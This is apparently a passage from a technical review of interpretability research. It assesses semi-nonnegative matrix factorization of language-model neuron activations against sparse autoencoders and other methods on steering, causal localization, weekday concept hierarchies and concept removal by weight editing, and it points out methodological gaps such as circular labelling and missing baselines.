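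The output labels used in later layers create a circularity problem. GPT-4o-mini describes the tokens that f promotes, the researchers add f to the model, and GPT-4o-mini checks whether the resulting text matches the description. Even a random combination of neurons promotes some tokens, and it would get credit whenever those tokens suggested a theme. Shafran and colleagues used output labels for all methods in these layers, so the circularity doesn't obviously favor SNMF over SAEs. SNMF also beat the SAEs in early layers, where the labels came from inputs. But the absolute scores in later layers are probably inflated. Difference-in-means vectors apparently also got new labels from their own top tokens. If so, they no longer shared a concept with the SNMF features they were built to match.

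A control with random groups of neurons would show how much of the score comes from this procedure. The detection and steering comparisons include neither this control nor a single-neuron baseline, although the case for SNMF is that groups are better units than individual neurons. Barez and colleagues list random activations and neuron-level analysis among the baselines that interpretability research often omits.

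GPT-4o-mini also wrote the sentences used for fitting, labelled the features and graded the results. Any bias it has toward one kind of text could affect every stage of the test.

The grading prompts came from AxBench, a benchmark for steering and concept detection that Wu, Arora and colleagues released in 2025. AxBench gives every method the same list of concepts, but Shafran and colleagues let each method supply its own. They also dropped AxBench's grade for following instructions because they used base models, which are not trained to do so. They say they otherwise stayed as close to AxBench as they could, but these changes mean their scores are not comparable with published AxBench scores. Because they used a single opening phrase, the scores also don't show whether a feature steers equally well in other contexts.

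Together, these problems cast more doubt on the claim that SNMF beats the public SAEs than on the claim that its features have real effects. Barez and colleagues call SNMF "competitive", which is more modest than "outperform" in the original abstract, although Shafran and Geva helped write both papers.

### Causal localization

A feature can push text toward a topic without being the part of the model that normally carries the information. Causal localization tests more directly whether a feature carries it. Suppose the model is processing "Paris", and a method picks out one part of its representation as holding the country. A researcher replaces that part with the corresponding part from "Tokyo". If the method is right, the model should now answer "Japan" when asked for the country but still answer "French" when asked for the language.

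This is the idea of RAVEL, a test by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) that covers the continent, country and language of places. RAVEL is one of the tasks in MIB, a mechanistic interpretability benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025). Another MIB task is to find the variable that points to the position of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. Shafran and colleagues cite RAVEL and MIB as evidence that SAEs do poorly in causal tests, but they report no SNMF results on either.

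Several of the same researchers did use MIB for a newer method. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) modelled the residual stream with a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), which divides the space of activations into regions instead of looking for directions that apply everywhere. Each region k has a center μ_k and a small set of directions W_k along which its members vary. An activation x in that region is

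x = μ_k + W_k z + noise

where z gives the position within the region. A region might cover films, for example, with directions inside it that separate fantasy from detective stories. The largest mixtures had 32,000 regions with ten directions each, and the training data contained 100 million activations. For the MIB tests, the team trained much smaller mixtures on the benchmark's own training examples.

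MIB lets unsupervised methods use labelled examples to choose among their features. A procedure called desiderata-based masking learns which features to swap, and the score measures how accurately the swaps change the model's answers. The table gives the scores in percent. "Masking" is the same procedure applied to the model's raw dimensions, and DAS (distributed alignment search) uses the labelled examples to learn new directions.

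| Model and task | PCA | SAE | MFA | Masking | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
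| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the SAEs on all eight tasks, and the SAEs did worse than masking on raw dimensions in six. However, MFA was trained on the benchmark's training examples, which probably helped it, while the SAEs were trained on general text. Dividing the space into regions did not help on every task. On RAVEL, a single factor analyzer with no regions scored as well as the mixture. On the multiple-choice task, the single analyzer reached only about 35 percent in both models, far below the mixture.

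Shafran, Ronen and colleagues also ran a steering test with the same opening words and grading prompts as the SNMF study. They moved the activation part of the way toward a region's center instead of adding a direction. This method beat SAEs and difference-in-means in most settings, roughly doubling the median score on Gemma. Labels for both regions and SAE features came from inputs, which avoids the circularity of output labels.

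Two supervised approaches beat every unsupervised method in this test. One put a sentence naming the concept before the opening words. The other, ReFT-r1 from AxBench, learns a steering direction from labelled examples. The SNMF study included neither, so SNMF's advantage over difference-in-means doesn't show that it is better than supervised steering in general. Someone who already knows which concept they want will probably find a prompt easier and more effective.

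This newer work does not include SNMF among its baselines for localization or steering. The two sets of steering scores aren't directly comparable because they come from different concepts, labels and parts of the model.

Running SNMF on MIB looks feasible. One would solve for the coefficients y and y′ of two inputs, copy the selected entries of y′ into y, and add the resulting change in Zy to the first input's activations. This preserves whatever the factorization failed to reconstruct. But the swap changes only what one MLP layer contributes, and the residual stream may already carry the country from earlier layers, so a low score could mean that the information is elsewhere. The fairest comparison would be with an SAE trained on the same layer's neuron activations.

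## Using the neuron groups: concept hierarchies and knowledge removal

Shafran and colleagues used the neurons that features share to study how narrow concepts relate to broad ones. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) edited the neurons of selected features to remove knowledge from a model.

### Repeated factorization

To find broader concepts, one can factorize the feature matrix itself. After fitting A ≈ Z_0 Y_0, the procedure fits Z_0 ≈ Z_1 Y_1, then Z_1 ≈ Z_2 Y_2, and so on, with a smaller k each time. Shafran and colleagues used 400, 200, 100 and 50 features. Y_1 is a 200 × 400 matrix whose columns each give the mixture of broad features that best reconstructs one narrow feature. A large coefficient links a broad feature (the parent) to a narrow one (its child), and a threshold removes weak links.

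Suppose a "Saturday" feature has neuron weights (2, 1, 0) and a "Sunday" feature has (2, 0, 1). The single feature that best reconstructs both is their average, (2, 0.5, 0.5). The shared neuron keeps its full weight, while the neurons that appear in only one feature keep half of theirs. A winner-take-all step that kept only the largest weight would leave just the shared neuron.

A final stage adjusts all the matrices together by gradient descent, to reduce the error of the whole chain:

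½ ‖A − Z_L Y_L … Y_1 Y_0‖²

Here L is the last level. The paper doesn't explain how this stage keeps the coefficients nonnegative. To label a broad feature, one multiplies the coefficient matrices up to its level, Y_i … Y_1 Y_0, which gives the feature's strength at each original token. (The appendix has this product in the reverse order, in which the matrix shapes don't match.)

Shafran and colleagues applied the procedure to GPT-2 Small, using 200 generated sentences about days, months and other units of time. Features for single days merged into features for the middle and end of the week, and then into one for days of the week. A "weekend" feature was active on "Saturday", "Sunday" and "weekend". With a more general dataset, features about dining merged, as did features about music and some that shared only grammar. The team chose the dining, music and grammar examples by hand from a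 larger pool.

They describe this merging as the inverse of feature splitting in SAEs, where one feature of a small SAE corresponds to several narrower features of a larger one. They suggest that splitting may reflect how the model combines neurons and need not be a by-product of SAE training. The analogy is loose because repeated factorization makes some merging inevitable, since 200 features have to reconstruct 400, whereas the small and large SAEs are trained separately on the activations, so their features are not guaranteed to match. A closer comparison would fit SNMF directly to A, once with k = 50 and once with k = 400, and then look for matching features.

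### The weekday study

To see which neurons the day features share, Shafran and colleagues marked the neurons with the largest weights in each feature and counted the marked neurons that each pair of features had in common. If Z̄ contains a 1 for each marked neuron and a 0 elsewhere, the counts are the entries of Z̄ᵀZ̄. (The paper has Z̄Z̄ᵀ, which would compare neurons instead of features.)

The features for the seven days of the week all shared a core of neurons and had little overlap with randomly chosen features. The Saturday and Sunday features shared more neurons with each other than with the weekday features, and the weekday features also shared more among themselves.

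The team then amplified groups of neurons while GPT-2 Large processed the words "I think that". The groups were the core and, for each day, the exclusive neurons, which appear in that day's feature but not in the other days' features. The table shows how much each intervention changed the logits of the seven day names, with one column per amplified group and one row per day name. A logit is the score from which the model computes a token's probability, and adding 1 to it multiplies the token's odds against an unchanged token by about 2.7.

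| Day name | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Shared core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2.0 | −3.3 | −2.7 | −0.9 | −2.9 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 5.8 |
| Tuesday | −0.8 | 0.5 | −3.2 | −1.0 | −2.8 | −0.7 | −1.7 | 5.7 |
| Wednesday | −1.0 | −2.2 | 2.5 | 0.6 | −2.7 | −0.1 | −1.6 | 5.4 |
| Thursday | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.7 | 4.5 | −1.6 | −0.7 | −2.0 | 5.8 |
| Friday | −0.8 | −2.4 | −4.3 | −0.1 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 6.0 |
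| Saturday | −1.1 | −3.2 | −3.2 | −1.7 | −1.9 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 5.4 |
| Sunday | −0.1 | −2.8 | −2.7 | −0.5 | −2.6 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 |

The core raised all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Each day's exclusive neurons raised that day and lowered nearly all the others. Sunday's, for instance, raised "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the other days by 0.4 to 2.0. Tuesday's neurons mostly suppressed the other days, raising "Tuesday" by only 0.5 but lowering every other day by at least 2.2.

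Two of the 42 effects on other days are exceptions. Thursday's neurons raised "Wednesday" by 0.6, and Saturday's raised "Sunday" by 0.7. Both involve neighbouring days, and for six of the seven groups of exclusive neurons, the other day with the highest value in the table comes directly before or after the amplified day. This fits earlier work by Engels and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle. A tree that divides the week into weekdays and weekend doesn't capture that order.

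The intervention is good evidence that the exclusive neurons distinguish between days. The core's specificity is harder to judge because the paper doesn't report the effect on other tokens. Raising every logit by the same amount would leave the probabilities unchanged, so it matters whether the core also raises the logits of month names or unrelated words. A control with random neurons would also help.

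The study's results also come from different models. The hierarchy of day features comes from GPT-2 Small and the logit changes from GPT-2 Large. The paper doesn't name the model used for the neuron counts. Neurons in one model have no fixed counterparts in another, so these results together don't show how a single mechanism works from start to finish.

### Parent and child features

Shafran and colleagues ran a broader test on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For each of 50 random nouns, they used ConceptNet, a public database of relations between concepts, to find parts, members and materials, such as the tires of a car. A language model wrote five sentences for each of these, 873 in total. The team factorized the activations into 500 features and then into 200, and counted a narrow feature as a child of a parent feature if it supplied at least 2.5 percent of the parent's total coefficients.

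They then amplified each parent and each child separately on 20 prompts and measured coverage, the share of the children's ten most promoted tokens that also appear among the parent's 50 most promoted. Coverage averaged 0.46 for 93 parents in Llama and 0.37 for 67 parents in Gemma, compared with 0.05 and 0.00 for randomly paired features. The team concluded that the hierarchies are properties of the model's activations and "not artifacts of the SNMF decomposition".

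The test doesn't support that conclusion, because the factorization makes parents resemble their children. Before sparsification and fine-tuning, each parent is a weighted combination of narrow features, as in the Saturday and Sunday example. W_V is linear, so the parent's direction in the residual stream is the same combination of the narrow features' directions and will tend to promote many of the same tokens. A parent made by averaging several unrelated features should also score well above a random pair, so it would be a better baseline.

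Two further results add little. The children of one parent shared almost no top tokens, which the team took as a sign that they specialize in different sub-concepts. But randomly chosen features shared almost none either (the diversity scores were 0.99 and 1.00), so unrelated features that the factorization had forced together would give the same result. The team also computed coverage for each child separately and found nearly the same average as for the children combined, which they took to mean that the parent is related to every child. But when the children's token lists are the same length and barely overlap, the two averages must be nearly equal, even if one child accounts for most of the coverage.

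The weekday overlaps are better evidence of structure in the model, because a single factorization doesn't require the day features to share neurons. But with fewer features (a smaller k), or another solution that fits equally well, the shared core could have become a separate "day" feature.

### Removing a concept from the weights

Developers may want to remove certain knowledge from a model, such as dangerous, private or copyrighted information. Suslik and colleagues used SNMF to find where an MLP layer holds a concept and then changed the layer's weights. For each concept, they took 300 sentences from related Wikipedia pages and 300 from Wikipedia in general, and factorized each layer's activations separately. They used 100 features per layer for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B and 200 for that of Llama-3.1-8B.

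They kept a feature if its average coefficient on tokens found only in the concept sentences was more than twice its average on tokens found only in the neutral sentences. They then prompted a language model to describe each remaining feature from its top tokens, without naming the target concept, and used a second prompt to check whether the description matched the concept. Withholding the name at first makes it less likely that a general feature about magic is counted as one about Harry Potter.

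The edit changes the output vectors v_j of neurons that belong to a selected feature. With f̂ as the feature's direction W_V z scaled to unit length, the update is:

v_j ← v_j − δ (v_j · f̂) f̂

A strength of δ = 1 removes the part of v_j that points along f̂. Larger values reverse that part, so at δ = 4 it is three times its original size and points the opposite way. Suslik and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 10, so "removal" exactly describes only the weakest setting. They made the same kind of change to the neurons' input weights, which determine when the neurons become active. The edits affected fewer than 3 percent of MLP neurons in Gemma and fewer than 5 percent in Llama.

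They compared their method with two existing ones on 18 concepts, including baseball, uranium and World War II. RMU trains the model to produce scrambled internal representations of text about the concept, and CRISP trains it to suppress SAE features related to the concept. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that Llama answered correctly, where guessing would give 25 percent. MMLU is a test of general knowledge, and EMBER is an additional edit to the model's token embeddings.

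| Method | Concept (lower is better) | Similar topics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.4 | 92.4 | 65.0 |
| SNMF | 43.8 | 75.1 | 58.7 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76.6 | 59.3 |
| RMU | 22.8 | 78.0 | 62.2 |
| EMBER | 45.8 | 85.4 | 63.6 |
| SNMF + EMBER | 29.1 | 76.4 | 60.4 |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9 | 79.2 | 60.4 |
| RMU + EMBER | 22.2 | 81.6 | 62.0 |

On its own, SNMF removed less of the concept than CRISP or RMU and damaged other knowledge more. On Gemma, it matched RMU's concept score but again lost more of the other knowledge. When the models had to write answers instead of choosing from options, SNMF preserved more knowledge of similar topics than either of the other methods, but it also left more of the concept intact.

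PISCES, an older method that edits MLP weights using SAE features, is a closer comparison because it also needs no further training. On the eight concepts that both methods covered, SNMF reduced Llama's multiple-choice accuracy to 38.2 percent, while PISCES reduced it to 51.5 percent. However, PISCES preserved more knowledge of similar topics (82.0 percent against 67.0 percent). It also removed more knowledge from written answers, which is what its developers designed it to do.

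EMBER changes the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Like SNMF, it factorizes a matrix, but it allows negative coefficients and uses sparsity to limit the number of tokens per feature. To remove a concept, it subtracts the concept's features from the embeddings of the tokens that use them, at most 174 tokens in Llama. After the edits for Harry Potter, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry but could no longer identify the fictional wizard. The edits can also have side effects. With Valentine's Day removed, Llama got stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic movie.

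On Llama, SNMF combined with EMBER did best on relearning, a test of how much of the removed knowledge comes back. Accuracy on the concept afterwards was 35 percent, compared with 70 percent for RMU and 76 percent for CRISP. Adding EMBER to those two methods lowered their figures to 47 and 52 percent. On Gemma, SNMF with EMBER did not lead, ending at about 44 percent compared with 42 percent for CRISP with EMBER.

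SNMF seems to account for part of the advantage on Llama. In a smaller experiment with five concepts, accuracy with SNMF alone rose from 45 to 54 percent, compared with 23 to 68 for RMU and 33 to 74 for CRISP. SNMF removed less knowledge at first than the other two methods, but less of the removed knowledge came back.

Suslik and colleagues also tried replacing the factorization in EMBER with SAEs. On a combined measure of removal, preserved knowledge and fluency, SAEs they trained on the embeddings scored 0.41 for Gemma and 0.25 for Llama, compared with 0.72 and 0.79 for the factorization. They point out that a vocabulary is a small, fixed set of vectors, whereas SAEs need large and varied data.

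### Neuron circuits and communities

Two other studies from 2026, which did not use SNMF, found that small groups of neurons can control a model's behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. One task was to choose between verbs such as "is" and "are". They ranked Llama's neurons by estimated influence on the choice, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average activations. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's usual preference for the correct verb, and circuits made of SAE features were no smaller.

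Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used the MLP layer's output, where W_V has already mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from the activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from the output. SNMF also uses the activations, which makes the lack of a single-neuron baseline in its tests more serious.

In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons, picked 23 with informative descriptions, and sorted them into six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. They list automatic grouping of neurons as an open problem, and SNMF might help with it. In their main text, they mention SNMF only once, as compatible with their approach, and don't compare the two. They also describe SNMF as having no reconstruction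 error, which is wrong because ZY only approximates A.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for neuron groups without choosing the behaviours first. For each of ten million prompts, they found the five neurons per layer with the most influence on Llama's next token. They then linked neurons that appeared together unusually often and divided the resulting network into communities. Unlike SNMF features, a community can span many layers.

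One community of six neurons helps the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing all six changed the predictions greatly, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. Removing any one of them made almost no difference, which suggests they are partly redundant. The team also tried keeping the six, plus four neurons that are influential on many kinds of text, and removing all other MLP neurons in the same six layers. The divergence was then only 0.053.

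Communities of up to 128 neurons passed such tests in at least one layer for 10.3 percent of new prompts. Groups with shuffled members passed for about 3 percent in a smaller run, so the communities are clearly better than chance but leave most predictions unexplained. Most communities complete common phrases or suppress particular words. Only 9 percent concern topics, the kind of concept that SNMF studies have mostly examined.

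When Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons by activation alone, ignoring their influence on the prediction, coverage was slightly lower than for the shuffled groups. SNMF could have a similar problem because it also groups neurons by activation, and neurons can be active together without much effect on the next token. However, SNMF fits patterns across the whole layer and doesn't just pick the most active neurons.

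SNMF has the advantage that its features can share neurons, as the weekday features do, whereas each division of the network puts a neuron in only one community. Shilov and colleagues neither cite SNMF nor compare their method with it, so it is unclear whether the two methods would find the same groups in Llama-3.1-8B, which both teams studied.
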